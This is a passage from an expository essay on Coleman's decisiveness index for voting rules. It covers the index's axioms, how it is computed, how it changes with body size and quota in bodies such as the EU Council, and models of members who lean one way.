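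One objection to the result is that a dictator and a nine-member jury that needs five votes both score 1/2, although the dictator can act alone and the jury has to bring five people together. The objection is weaker than it looks, because whether a majority finds it harder to act than a dictator depends on which way its members lean. In Carreras, Freixas and Puente's figures, if every juror votes to acquit with probability 0.4, the jury acquits with probability 0.2666, so it is less likely to acquit than a single juror. If each juror's probability is 0.8, the jury's rises to 0.9804, and it is more likely to acquit than a single juror.

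Duality therefore seems a reasonable requirement for a measure that describes a voting rule without regard to voters' opinions. It is a poor assumption for predicting how often a particular council will approve proposals, because people usually draft proposals to pass.

### Two bodies that must both agree

The product property excludes more than any of the others. Pritchard, Reyhani and Wilson (2012), in *Power Measures Derived from the Sequential Query Process*, propose an index that violates it. Imagine someone who approaches the members in random order until those approached so far would be enough to pass a proposal. A rule that is hard to satisfy makes this search long. The index is

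1 − (expected number of members approached) / (n + 1).

For a body of t members under unanimity, the search always takes all t steps, so the value is 1 − t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1). With ten members, the value is 1/11, whereas δ is 1/1,024. For three members under majority rule, the search always takes two steps, so the value is 1 − 2/4 = 1/2, the same as δ.

Two other methods give the same index as the search. One draws a coalition size from 0 to n, with every size equally likely, then draws a random coalition of that size and finds the probability that it wins. The other averages the index for a common probability p over all p from 0 to 1. This average keeps the idle-member and transfer properties because the index for each p has them, and it keeps duality because it weights p and 1 − p equally. But it lacks the product property. When two members must both agree, the average is 1/3, while the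 product property requires 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The table sets δ beside an index that violates duality and this one, which violates the product property.

| Rule | δ | Every member says yes with probability 0.4 | Average over all probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Unanimity of two | 25% | 16% | 33.3% |
| Unanimity of three | 12.5% | 6.4% | 25% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 35.2% | 50% |
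| Committee [5; 4, 2, 1] | 37.5% | 25.6% | 41.7% |
| Five votes of nine | 50% | 26.7% | 50% |
| Seven votes of nine | 9.0% | 2.5% | 30% |

Pritchard and colleagues compared their index, the average, with δ on all 28 four-member rules that differ in more than the members' names. The average never reverses δ's ranking of two rules, and it separates some rules that δ leaves tied, so they conclude that it appears to discriminate better. In larger bodies, however, the two indices can disagree. A committee of three that needs unanimity acts more easily than a committee of nine that needs seven votes according to δ (12.5% against 9.0%), but less easily according to the average (25% against 30%). Accepting or rejecting the product property can therefore change which of two rules counts as more agile.

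The average is one of many indices that become possible. Any other way of averaging works, provided that it gives p and 1 − p the same weight. If all the weight goes to p = 0 and p = 1, so that members always all vote the same way, every rule scores 1/2, from unanimity to the fire alarm. That index has the idle-member, duality and transfer properties, but it is useless because it can't distinguish between rules. A further condition is needed to rule out such indices, and in the derivation that condition is the product property.

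The United States Congress is a good test of whether the product property is reasonable. Carreras, Freixas and Puente model it as three bodies that must all agree, a president, a House of 435 members and a Senate of 101, and leave out the override of a presidential veto. Each body has an odd number of members and decides by simple majority, so each scores 1/2, and the product property gives the system 1/8. The average over all p gives it a little over a third. The average is higher because, under it, passage by the House is evidence that the bill has wide appeal, which makes the Senate and the president more likely to agree.

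The product property amounts to the independence assumption of the coin-toss model, restated as an axiom about pairs of bodies. Anyone who rejects independent coin tosses as a description of voting should therefore reject the product property too, and the characterisation gives them no new reason to change their mind. The property can be defended only if δ is read as describing what the rule permits. Members of the Senate remain free to vote either way whatever the House has done, so every coalition in one house can occur with every coalition in the other, and the number of combinations is the product of the two houses' totals. I think this defence is adequate for comparing constitutions but not for forecasting.

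### What each coalition adds

Transfer has a longer history than the other properties. The usual axiom in cooperative game theory is additivity, meaning that the value of two games added together is the sum of their values. But two voting rules cannot be added, because a coalition that wins under both would score 2. Pradeep Dubey introduced transfer in 1975 as a substitute, and most later characterisations of power indices on simple games rely on it. *Semivalues as power indices* shows that transfer, together with symmetry, positivity and a condition on members whose votes add nothing to anyone else's, reduces the possible power indices to a single family, which includes those of Banzhaf and of Shapley and Shubik.

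In the Coleman–Shapley axioms, transfer means that removing a given coalition from the list of winning coalitions lowers the index by the same amount, whatever else is on the list. For δ, that amount is 1/2^n. Anyone who understands the index as a probability of passing must accept transfer, because for any two voting rules, the probability that a proposal passes under at least one of them plus the probability that it passes under both equals the sum of its probabilities of passing under each, whatever the probability of each pattern of votes.

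A designer who thinks in proportions could still disagree. In a ten-member body under unanimity, allowing one particular group of nine to act as well doubles the number of ways to pass a proposal. If the body already has hundreds of winning coalitions, allowing one more group of five to act barely changes that number. Both changes raise δ by 1/1,024, but the square root of δ would rise more in the first case. The square root also keeps the idle-member and product properties, and it ranks all rules in the same order as δ, so either measure works for someone who only wants to know which of two rules makes action easier. However, it violates transfer, and also duality, since it gives a dictator's rule about 0.71.

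Dropping transfer allows indices that differ by more than a change of scale. With up to three members, the other properties still determine every value. The committee [5; 4, 2, 1], for instance, needs the member with weight 4 and at least one of the other two, which gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 without inclusion–exclusion. With four members, the other properties no longer determine every value. A rule that requires three votes out of four is not its own dual and does not split into separate bodies, so an index could give it 9/10, as long as it gave 1/10 to the dual, which requires only two votes. The stricter rule would then have the higher index. Transfer excludes this and gives 5/16 to the three-vote rule and 11/16 to its dual.

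The idle-member property is the least controversial of the four, because an observer without a vote should not make a body look more or less able to act. It is redundant only because the product property is so strong. Without the product property, an index could, for example, count only the coalitions that contain exactly half of the members, or average the results for the two middle sizes when the number of members is odd. This index has the duality and transfer properties but violates the idle-member property. It gives a two-member body under unanimity a value of 0, because neither member can act alone, but the value rises to 1/6 if two idle members join.

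### A measure that ignores ease of action

*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, June 2026) characterises a different number for a whole voting body, which measures how concentrated power is among a few members. It is based on the Deegan–Packel index, a measure of individual power. A member's index is the chance of being picked when a minimal winning coalition is drawn at random and then one of its members is drawn at random. Abe's measure is proportional to the chance that two such draws pick the same member.

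Four axioms lead to the concentration measure. Members who belong to no minimal winning coalition do not affect the value. Unanimity of two members has half the concentration of a rule with a single member. The value of any rule is a kind of average over its minimal winning coalitions, with more weight on those that overlap. Finally, the unanimity rule has the same concentration as the rule under which any one member can act. This last axiom suits a measure of concentration, since all members are equal under both rules. It would make no sense for a measure of ease, because δ takes its extreme values at these two rules.

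Abe's figures for the UN Security Council show how much concentration differs from δ. The Council's rule requires all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others, which gives a concentration of 0.081. If fewer permanent members had to agree, concentration would fall to 0.067 when two were enough, then rise to 0.072 when one was enough, because the other members would then be the stronger group. δ, by contrast, can only rise as a requirement becomes weaker.

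Abe points out that a nine-member body that needs all nine votes has the same concentration as one that needs five, although the second can pass proposals far more easily. Abe links the difference to the "abundance" of winning coalitions, especially small ones, and calls a formal measure of decisiveness "an important topic for future research". Coleman's fraction is already such a measure. It is 1/512 for the first body and 1/2 for the second, and it gives more weight to small winning coalitions, since in a body of nine a winning pair makes 128 coalitions win and a winning group of eight makes only two win.

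## How is the index computed, and how does it change with size and quota?

The most direct way to compute δ is to list every coalition, as we did for the three-member committee. This gives an exact answer for any voting rule, but each extra member doubles the number of coalitions. According to *Penrose Voting System and Optimal Quota*, a body of 25 has more than 33.5 million coalitions and a body of 27 has 134 million. A computer can list 134 million in seconds, but a body of 40 has about 1.1 trillion, and a body of 60 has more than a billion billion. Listing is therefore practical only for bodies of up to about 30 members.

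### Exact counts without a list

If all members have one vote, we can count by coalition size, as with the nine-member jury, and the sum never has more than n + 1 terms. If a body has a few classes of identical members, we can count by size within each class. Suppose a proposal needs at least two of three large members and at least three of six small ones. The large members can meet their requirement in 4 ways and the small ones in 42, so 4 × 42 = 168 of the 512 coalitions win, and δ is 32.8%.

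Generating functions handle weights that differ. Each member with weight w gets a factor (1 + x^w), in which the 1 stands for a no and the x^w for a yes. Multiplying the factors out means picking one term from each, and the exponents of the chosen terms add up to the votes in favour. For the committee [5; 4, 2, 1],

(1 + x^4)(1 + x^2)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x^2 + x^3 + x^4 + x^5 + x^6 + x^7.

The number in front of x^t is the number of coalitions with exactly t votes. Three coalitions have 5 votes or more, which again gives 3/8.

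The method saves more work when many coalitions share a total. In 1958 the Council of the six founding states of what is now the EU had the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. The product (1 + x^4)^3 (1 + x^2)^2 (1 + x) has 64 coalitions in it, and its terms from x^12 upwards are

4x^12 + 4x^13 + 2x^14 + 2x^15 + x^16 + x^17.

These add up to 14 winning coalitions, so δ is 14/64, or 21.9%.

A computer counts the coalitions with each possible total weight, updating the counts once per member. With 27 members and a total weight of 1,385, this takes about 37,000 additions, compared with 134 million coalitions to check one by one. The number of additions grows with both the number of members and the total weight. If the weights are populations in the millions, they have to be rounded first, and the answer is then exact only for the rounded weights.

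Double majorities need a second variable. Each member's factor becomes (1 + x^w y), so that the exponent of y counts the members in favour. For the committee the product is

1 + xy + x^2 y + x^4 y + x^3 y^2 + x^5 y^2 + x^6 y^2 + x^7 y^3.

Suppose a proposal needs at least four votes and at least two members. The term x^4 y represents the member with four votes acting alone, which is not enough to pass the proposal. The three terms x^5 y^2, x^6 y^2 and x^7 y^3 meet both conditions, so δ is 3/8. It would be 4/8 without the second condition. For 27 members and a total weight of 1,385, the two-variable table takes about a million additions, which is still trivial.

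### Approximations

The number of yes votes is a sum of independent coin tosses, each worth some member's weight. Its average is half the total weight W, and its variance is a quarter of the sum of the squared weights. When no member dominates, such a sum follows the bell-shaped normal distribution closely, which gives

δ ≈ 1 − Φ( (q − ½ − W/2) / (½ √(w1² + ... + wn²)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The ½ after q corrects for the fact that votes come in whole numbers.

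| Body | Exact δ | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Committee [5; 4, 2, 1] | 37.5% | 33.1% |
| 6 votes of 9 | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| EU Council of 1995 (15 members, 62 of 87 votes) | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 18 votes of 27 | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| 66 votes of 99 | 0.059% | 0.065% |

The formula can be computed with a calculator and a table of Φ. Lindner (2005) shows in *Preference Aggregation versus Truth-tracking* that it works if and only if the largest weight divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights shrinks to zero as members join. That ratio is 0.87 in the committee, 0.40 in the Council of 1995 and 0.19 in a body of 27 members with equal weights. The formula is also less reliable for comparing two very strict rules, because the absolute error in the last row of the table is tiny but still a tenth of δ.

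Simulation can estimate δ for rules that are too large to list and too irregular for a formula. The computer tosses a coin for each member, checks whether the resulting coalition wins, and repeats this N times. The share of wins estimates δ with a standard error of √(δ(1 − δ)/N). Strict rules are the hardest to simulate because wins are rare. For 18 votes of 27, 10,000 rounds give a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. For 66 votes of 99, 10,000 rounds would produce about six wins, and reducing the standard error to 1% of δ would take some 17 million rounds.

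Axenovich and Roy (2009), in *On the structure of minimal winning coalitions in simple voting games*, tested whether any of three visible features could rank rules by δ without counting winning coalitions: the number of veto members, the number of members whose vote ever matters, and the size of the smallest group that can block. Among proper rules that have equally many minimal winning coalitions, all of one size, none of the three ranks rules reliably. For example, a body with three veto members can have more winning coalitions than a body with one.

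### The same two-thirds in a larger body

Suppose all members have one vote and a proposal needs two thirds of them.

| Members | Yes votes needed | δ | Standard deviation of the yes share | δ under simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 28.9 points | 50% |
| 9 | 6 | 25.4% | 16.7 points | 50% |
| 27 | 18 | 6.1% | 9.6 points | 50% |
| 99 | 66 | 0.06% | 5.0 points | 50% |

Under a two-thirds quota, the index falls as the body grows because of the law of large numbers. If each member votes by tossing a fair coin, the share voting yes tends to be closer to half in a larger body. Two thirds is 16.7 percentage points above half. With nine members, that is one standard deviation, a gap that often occurs by chance. With 99 members, it is more than three standard deviations.

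δ falls unevenly as the voting body grows, because the required number of votes is a whole number. Under a two-thirds rule, δ is 31% with four members (three must agree), 19% with five (four must agree) and 34% with six (four must agree).

The decline is also faster than the word "tends" suggests. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* derives a ceiling for any weighted rule with a quota of at least half. With the quota and the weights written as shares of the total, it is

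δ ≤ exp( −2 (q − ½)² / (w1² + ... + wn²) ).

For n members with equal votes and a two-thirds quota, δ is at most e^(−n/18). This bound is loose, giving 22% for 27 members when the true value is 6.1%, but it proves that δ shrinks at least exponentially as the body grows.

People who write voting rules have missed that a body can become less able to act as it grows, even if its quota stays at the same percentage of the votes. Felsenthal and Machover point out in *Enlargement of the EU and Weighted Voting in its Council of Ministers* that the Council kept its quota at about 71% of the votes through four enlargements, evidently to leave things as they were. But its decisiveness index, δ, fell from 21.9% in 1958 to 7.8% in 1995.

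Part of that fall came from rounding. Lindner recalculated the series with a quota of exactly 71%. In 1958 this would have raised the requirement from 12 votes to 13 out of 17 and cut δ to 15.6%. Between 1973 and 1981, δ would have risen slightly, from 13.1% to 13.7%, although a tenth member had joined. Rounding up to whole votes would have made the effective quota 42 of 58 votes (72.4%) in 1973 but 45 of 63 (71.4%) in 1981. At least in a small body, changing the quota by one vote can affect δ more than adding a member.

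### When a few members stay large

Felsenthal and Machover stated the size effect without a general proof, which Lindner later supplied. In her model, a few large voters keep fixed weights, while the number of small voters grows without limit and their combined weight stays fixed. Each small voter's weight must become negligible relative to the combined weight of the other small voters. The small voters vote independently, each with the same probability of voting yes, which we take to be 1/2 here.

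In the limit, the small voters act like a block that casts half its weight for every proposal. The large voters then decide among themselves, with the quota reduced by that amount. If there are no large voters, the index δ tends to 0 when the quota is above half the total weight, to 1 when it is below half, and to 1/2 when it is exactly half.

Shareholder meetings are Lindner's example of a body with large voters. Say three shareholders own 20%, 15% and 10% of a company and a great many small investors own the other 55%. Half of the small investors' votes, or 27.5% of all votes, go in favour of any motion.

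| Quota | Votes needed from the three large holders | Which of them must agree | Limit of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | any two | 1/2 |
| 60% | 32.5% | the holders of 20% and 15% | 1/4 |
| 66.7% | 39.2% | all three | 1/8 |
| 75% | 47.5% | impossible, as they hold only 45% | 0 |

So a large body can keep some power to act under a supermajority rule. With a two-thirds rule, this company's δ stays at 12.5% no matter how many small investors buy shares. The EU Council is closer to the case without large voters, since each enlargement has reduced the share of its largest members.

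### Why simple majority escapes

Under simple majority, the threshold is at the centre of the distribution. As the yes share concentrates around half, it does so equally on both sides, so half of the probability stays above the threshold. With an odd number of equal members, δ is exactly 50% at every size. Lindner's limit is also 50% when the quota is half the total weight, whatever the weights of the large voters.

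With an even number of members, δ is 50% minus half the probability of a tie. It rises from 31% with four members to 38% with ten and 46% with a hundred, so larger even-numbered bodies are slightly more able to act. However, adding a tenth member to a body of nine lowers δ from 50% to 38%.

Unequal weights can also produce ties. Roy (2008), in *The Exact Lower Bound for the Coleman Index*, works out numerical bounds on δ for a special class of simple majority games. A cruder bound for all weighted bodies takes only a few lines. If every weight is positive, a coalition with exactly half the votes cannot contain another coalition with exactly half. A classical theorem by Emanuel Sperner limits how many coalitions can exist without any of them containing another: there can be no more than there are coalitions of the middle size. Hence

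δ ≥ 1/2 − C(n, m) / 2^(n+1),

where m is n/2 rounded down and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m members out of n. For 27 members the bound is 42.5%. However a designer distributes the votes among 27 members, simple majority cannot push δ below that, provided that every member has some votes.

### Unequal weights and higher quotas

A founder drafting the rules of a company does not know who will own its shares. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* deals with that situation by treating every division of the total weight among n members as equally likely. Its approximation for the average δ, at a quota q between half and all of the weight, is

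average δ ≈ 1 − Φ( √(2(n + 1)) × (q − ½) ).

At a two-thirds quota, this formula gives an average δ of about 10.6% for 27 members and 0.9% for 99, compared with 6.1% and 0.06% for equal votes. The average is higher because, with random weights, the sum of the squared weight shares averages 2/(n + 1), roughly twice its value under equal votes. A randomly weighted body of 27 therefore behaves much like a body of 14 members with equal votes. The same paper recommends using the formula to find the quota for a desired δ. For example, a randomly weighted body of 27 needs a quota of about 59% for an average δ of 25%.

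Leech and Machover (2002), in *Qualified Majority Voting*, isolated the effect of the quota in a planned Council of 27 states. They chose new weights for every quota so that each state's relative Banzhaf index stayed proportional to the square root of its population. This distribution gives citizens of all the states equal indirect influence, assuming each minister follows the majority at home.

| Quota | 51% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 78% | 99% |
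|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.7% | 10.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

As the quota rises from 55% to 75%, each increase of five percentage points cuts δ by 40% to 60%. From a quota of 78% upwards, δ stays at 1.5%, while Germany's weight rises linearly towards 100% of the total. If the weights were fixed, δ would keep falling towards 1 in 134 million, its value under unanimity.

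Leech and Machover call the straight line an open theoretical problem, but it may have a simple explanation. In their figures, Germany's power to prevent is 1 at these quotas, so Germany has a veto. Adding the same number of votes to a veto member's weight and to the quota doesn't change which coalitions win. The quota can therefore climb to 99% of the total votes while the rule stays the same, so a quota percentage means little without the weights.

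### Comparing bodies of different sizes

δ is a probability, so it has the same meaning in every body. Under coin-toss voting, a committee that needs 6 votes of 9 passes about four times as many proposals as a council that needs 18 of 27. Both require two thirds, so the council's lower δ doesn't mean that its constitution demands more consensus.

Felsenthal and Machover use a resistance coefficient, from their 1998 book *The Measurement of Voting Power*, that adjusts for size. If ω is the number of winning coalitions, it is

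R = (2^(n−1) − ω) / (2^(n−1) − 1).

The numerator is the number of winning coalitions by which the rule falls short of half of all coalitions. The denominator is the same shortfall under unanimity. R is therefore 0 for a simple majority of an odd number of members and 1 for unanimity, at any size. For 6 votes of 9,

R = (256 − 130) / 255 = 0.494,

and for 18 votes of 27,

R = (67,108,864 − 8,192,524) / 67,108,863 = 0.878.

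The correction matters for very small bodies. A two-member body requiring unanimity and a nine-member body requiring 6 votes have almost the same δ, 25% and 25.4%, but their R values are 1 and 0.494. By about ten members, R is practically equal to 1 − 2δ, so it carries the same information as δ on a reversed scale and still makes the two-thirds rule look much stricter in the larger body. This suits Felsenthal and Machover, who use R to show the Council's resistance rising from 0.58 in 1958 to 0.84 in 1995.

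A growing body has to lower its quota to remain about as decisive as one that requires 6 votes of 9 (67%). With 27 members, a quota of 16 votes (59%) gives a δ of 22%, and with 99 members, a quota of 53 (54%) gives about 27%. Whether lowering the quota is good advice depends almost entirely on the assumption that members vote by coin toss. If we instead average over all possible yes probabilities, as Pritchard and colleagues do, the chance of reaching two thirds drops only from 50% with three members to 34% with 99.

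## What if votes are not independent coin tosses?

The coin-toss model assumes that each member votes yes with probability 1/2 and that members vote independently. Real councils usually violate both assumptions, because people draft proposals to get them passed and members with similar interests tend to vote the same way. How much this undermines δ depends on what it is used for, and researchers have debated the question mostly in connection with the Council of the European Union.

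### Why one half?

Leech defends the probability of 1/2 as a statement about members' rights. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, compare it with equality before the law. From 1995, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each in the EU Council. This did not necessarily make them equally influential, because influence also depends on diplomatic skill, on what a government wants and on how badly it wants it. Equal weights equalised only the part of a country's influence that comes from the voting rule. Measuring that part alone means ignoring everything else about the members. Felsenthal and Machover call this going behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for judging institutions without knowing one's own place in them.

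Behind the veil of ignorance, they apply the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns all possibilities the same probability if nothing favours one over another. Applied to the 2^n coalitions, this gives the coin-toss model.

They illustrate this with a bet. You will gain £1 million if a council passes a bill and lose £1 million if it does not, and you know nothing except the council's voting rule. Your expected gain in millions of pounds is 2δ − 1. For the committee [5; 4, 2, 1], where δ is 3/8, you expect to lose £250,000. Suppose member 4 offers to sell you its vote. If you cast it for the bill, the bill passes with probability 3/4, and your expected gain becomes £500,000. The vote is therefore worth up to £750,000 to you, which is member 4's Banzhaf index times £1 million.

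Max Albert objected in 2003 that the principle of insufficient reason had been in disrepute since the nineteenth century. The principle does produce contradictions when the possibilities form a continuum. Suppose you know only that a square's side is at most one metre. The chance that the side is under half a metre is 1/2 if you treat all side lengths as equally likely, but 1/4 if you treat all areas as equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover reply that no such contradiction arises for a finite list of distinct, indivisible possibilities, and that the 2^n coalitions are such a list.

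Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argue in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices in the European Union* that conclusions from equal probabilities depend heavily on how one divides up the possible states of the world. With ten members and a unanimity rule, a proposal passes once in 1,024 times if all 1,024 coalitions are equally likely, but once in eleven times if the eleven possible numbers of yes votes, from 0 to 10, are equally likely.

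Felsenthal and Machover can answer that "five yes votes" can be divided further, since 252 different coalitions in a ten-member body have five members. That is a reason to start from coalitions, but I don't think it is sufficient. Giving all coalitions equal probability assumes that members vote independently, and someone who knows nothing about the members doesn't know that. The assumption that each member votes yes with probability 1/2 is easier to defend, because without information there is no reason to expect more yes votes than no votes.

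### Preferences, proposals and procedures

*Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (Garrett and Tsebelis, 1999) makes two broader objections to power indices. The first is that the indices either ignore what the governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results. The second is that they cannot capture the EU's legislative procedures, especially who sets the agenda. Garrett and Tsebelis call these problems "congenital" and recommend a different kind of game theory that models each actor's moves under the actual procedure.

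Felsenthal and Machover (2000) have a good answer on preferences in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*. They treat the voting rule as an "empty shell" that different governments will occupy over the years. Britain and Spain might be at opposite extremes on fishing but close together on another subject, and either might change its position after an election. A constitution that fits one year's preferences may fit badly ten years later. They also use the coin-toss figures as a benchmark, because measuring how much alliances and preferences change a member's influence requires knowing what that influence would be without them.

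They go further and recommend the coin-toss model as the best available estimate of long-run behaviour when nobody can foresee the issues. This claim is much weaker, because some features of behaviour are predictable even when the issues are not. In the EU, the European Commission, which is the executive, drafts proposals. The Council, the Commission and the European Parliament then amend them, often for a long time, and by the time the ministers vote the result is often close to a formality. Coleman warned that equal probabilities are suitable for analysing formal rules, but not for predicting what a body will do when more is known about its members.

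Felsenthal and Machover describe the long negotiation as a series of straw polls "in the shadow" of the formal rule. That explains why the quota still matters when the final vote is a formality, since everyone knows how much support a text needs. It also means that δ can't be the share of proposals a council will pass. Ministers under a strict rule may pass nearly everything that comes to a vote because they have already amended or dropped whatever lacked support.

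The objection about procedures is harder to answer. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the rules of several bodies can be combined into one composite rule, as with the two houses of Congress and the president. This covers everyone whose consent a law needs, but not the advantage of writing the text. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) openly restricts its model to a "take-it-or-leave-it" committee, which can only accept or reject what outsiders submit. A treaty fixes who may make proposals as firmly as it fixes the quota, so the veil of ignorance gives no reason to leave out proposal rights. Napel and Widgrén (2011), in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, took the same constitutional perspective as the defenders of power indices, analysed moves under the EU's consultation procedure, and still found a different distribution of power from the traditional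 indices.

### When members lean one way

The mathematics does not depend on fair coins. Let member i vote yes with probability x_i, independently of the others. The probability of a particular coalition S is the product of x_i for every member in S and 1 − x_j for every member outside it. Adding these products over all winning coalitions gives the chance of passage:

f(x1, ..., xn) = Σ (over winning S) Π (i in S) x_i × Π (j not in S) (1 − x_j).

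This function is the multilinear extension of the voting rule, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. Carreras (2004) uses it to generalise δ in the paper *α-Decisiveness In Simple Games*. He lists the members' probabilities of voting yes as α = (α1, ..., αn) and calls f(α1, ..., αn) the α-decisiveness of the rule. If every α is 1/2, the result is δ.

For the committee [5; 4, 2, 1], adding the three winning coalitions and simplifying gives

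f = x4 × (1 − (1 − x2)(1 − x1)),

where x4 is the probability for the member with four votes, and so on. Member 4 must agree, and at least one of the others must too. If member 4 votes yes with probability 0.9 and the others with 0.3, the chance of passage is 45.9%. If member 4 votes yes with probability 0.3 and the others with 0.9, it is only 29.7%, although the average member is now much more favourable.

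If every member votes yes with the same probability p, f depends only on p. For three members, it is 3p² − 2p³ under majority, p³ under unanimity and 2p² − p³ for the committee.

| Probability of a yes | Unanimity of three | Committee [5; 4, 2, 1] | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 15.3% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 63.7% | 78.4% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 89.1% | 97.2% |

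The gap between two rules therefore depends on p. In the nine-member jury, lowering the requirement from five votes to four helps the defendant proportionally more when the jurors are less likely to acquit. The change raises the chance of acquittal by almost half when the jurors toss coins. Carreras and colleagues calculate that it rises by 94% if each juror acquits with probability 0.4, but by less than 2% if the probability is 0.8.

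Members' individual power determines how quickly f moves away from δ. When only one member's probability changes, f changes at a constant rate equal to the chance that this member is critical. If the other members vote by fair coin toss, that rate is the member's Banzhaf index. Member 4's index is 3/4, so if its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of passage rises by 7.5 points, from 37.5% to 45%. If every member's probability rises from 0.5 by the same small amount, f rises at a rate equal to the sum of the Banzhaf indices. That sum is 5/4 for the committee and 3/2 for a majority of three, so a small shift towards yes by all members has more effect under the majority rule.

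### Large bodies and small leanings

The sum of the Banzhaf indices can be very large in a big body. Carreras and colleagues study bodies with an odd number of equal members under simple majority, where the decisiveness index δ is exactly 50%.

| Members | p = 0.5 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| 19 | 50% | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| 79 | 50% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| 199 | 50% | 92.2% | 99.8% |

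The figures for p below 1/2 mirror these, so 199 members who each vote yes with probability 0.45 pass only 7.8% of proposals. Carreras and colleagues prove that as the body grows, the chance of passage tends to 1 if p is above 1/2 and to 0 if p is below 1/2, and stays at 1/2 only if p is 1/2. With 199 members, moving p one percentage point away from 1/2 changes the chance of passage by about 11 percentage points.

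Their practical example is a company whose workers vote on a new incentive scheme. For a 60% chance of approval, the average worker must vote yes with a probability of about 51.3% if there are 101 workers, and about 50.4% if there are 1,001. If the workers make up their minds independently, a management that can shift opinion by one percentage point can therefore more or less decide a large ballot that starts out even.

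The chance of passage responds less sharply to p in bodies made up of smaller bodies. If nine members vote in three groups of three, and a proposal needs a majority in two of the groups, it passes with probability 71.6% at p = 0.6, compared with 73.3% if the nine members vote together. If two houses of 199 members each must both agree, δ is 25%, but the chance of passage is already 85% at p = 0.55. In a dictatorship, the chance of passage is p regardless of the number of powerless members.

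Leanings also change the effect of size under a fixed supermajority. With a two-thirds requirement, δ falls almost to zero as a body grows from nine members to 99. But if each member votes yes with probability p = 0.7, bodies of nine, 27 and 99 members pass 73.0%, 72.8% and about 80% of proposals. The law of large numbers explains both results, because in a large body almost everything fails if p is below the quota and almost everything passes if p is above it. The steep fall in δ as a council expands therefore describes evenly divided opinion well but is a poor guide to proposals that start with broad support.

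### A shared, unknown probability

A fixed p gives a forecast for one proposal, but p varies across proposals because some are more popular than others. *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices* (Straffin, 1977) models this variation in two ways. Under independence, each member's probability is a separate random number. Under homogeneity, all members share one random number. In both models the random numbers are uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

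Under the independence assumption, votes behave like fair coin tosses, because each member votes yes half the time on average and the members' probabilities are drawn independently. These probabilities need not be uniformly distributed. *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions* (Leech, 1989) proves for the Banzhaf index that it is enough for them to be independent and for each to average 1/2, and the same argument works for δ. Suppose every member is a partisan who has a 95% chance of voting yes on half of all proposals and a 5% chance on the other half. If the members' partisan leanings are unrelated, the body still passes a share δ of its proposals. So the coin-toss model can apply even when members have strong preferences.

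Under homogeneity the leanings do coincide. Two members vote the same way two thirds of the time instead of half, and ten members are unanimous, for or against, in 2 votes out of 11 instead of 1 in 512. To find the chance of passage, average f(p) over all values of p. Under unanimity f(p) is p^n, and its average is

∫ p^n dp = 1/(n + 1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1.

For any other rule, each winning coalition of size k adds the average of p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), which is 1 / ((n + 1) C(n, k)), where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of size k. If w_k of these win, the chance of passage is

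(1/(n + 1)) × Σ w_k / C(n, k), summed over k from 0 to n.

This is the homogeneous counterpart of δ. In the committee, two of the three pairs win, and so does the full coalition. The value is therefore 1/4 × (2/3 + 1) = 5/12.

In this formula, every number of yes votes from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). To see why without the integral, suppose each member draws a random number between 0 and 1 and votes yes if it is below p, which is another random number between 0 and 1. Among these n + 1 numbers, p is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on, so the number of members below it is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, or any other number up to n. The two ways of assigning equal probabilities in a ten-member body, to coalitions or to numbers of yes votes, therefore correspond to Straffin's two models.

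The formula also explains why the average equals the index of Pritchard and colleagues, which is based on a search through the members in random order. The fraction w_k / C(n, k) is the chance that a random group of k members wins, which is the chance that the search has ended after at most k members. The expected length of the search is the sum, over k from 0 to n, of the chance that it is still going after k members. That makes it

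n + 1 − Σ w_k / C(n, k).

Dividing the average length of the search by n + 1 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula above. In the committee, the search ends after two members in four of the six orders and after three in the other two, so its average length is 7/3 and the index is 1 − 7/12 = 5/12. The interest in this search came from elections. Someone who wants to change a result by persuading voters to vote strategically may know how many voters of each type there are but not who they are, and has to pay to find out one voter at a time.

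The curve f(p) ties these measures together. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1.

- δ is its height at p = 1/2.
- The sum of the Banzhaf indices is its slope at p = 1/2.
- The homogeneous counterpart of δ is the area under it.
- The sum of the Shapley–Shubik indices is its total rise.

The last point follows from Straffin's result that a member's Shapley–Shubik index is its average chance of being critical under homogeneity. It gives another reason why these indices add up to 1, whatever the rule. For a large body with equal votes and a two-thirds quota, the curve is almost a step from 0 to 1 at p = 2/3, so the area under it is close to 1/3 and the homogeneous figure hardly falls as the body grows. The homogeneous figure tends to be higher than δ for strict rules, and for the UN Security Council it is about six times as high.

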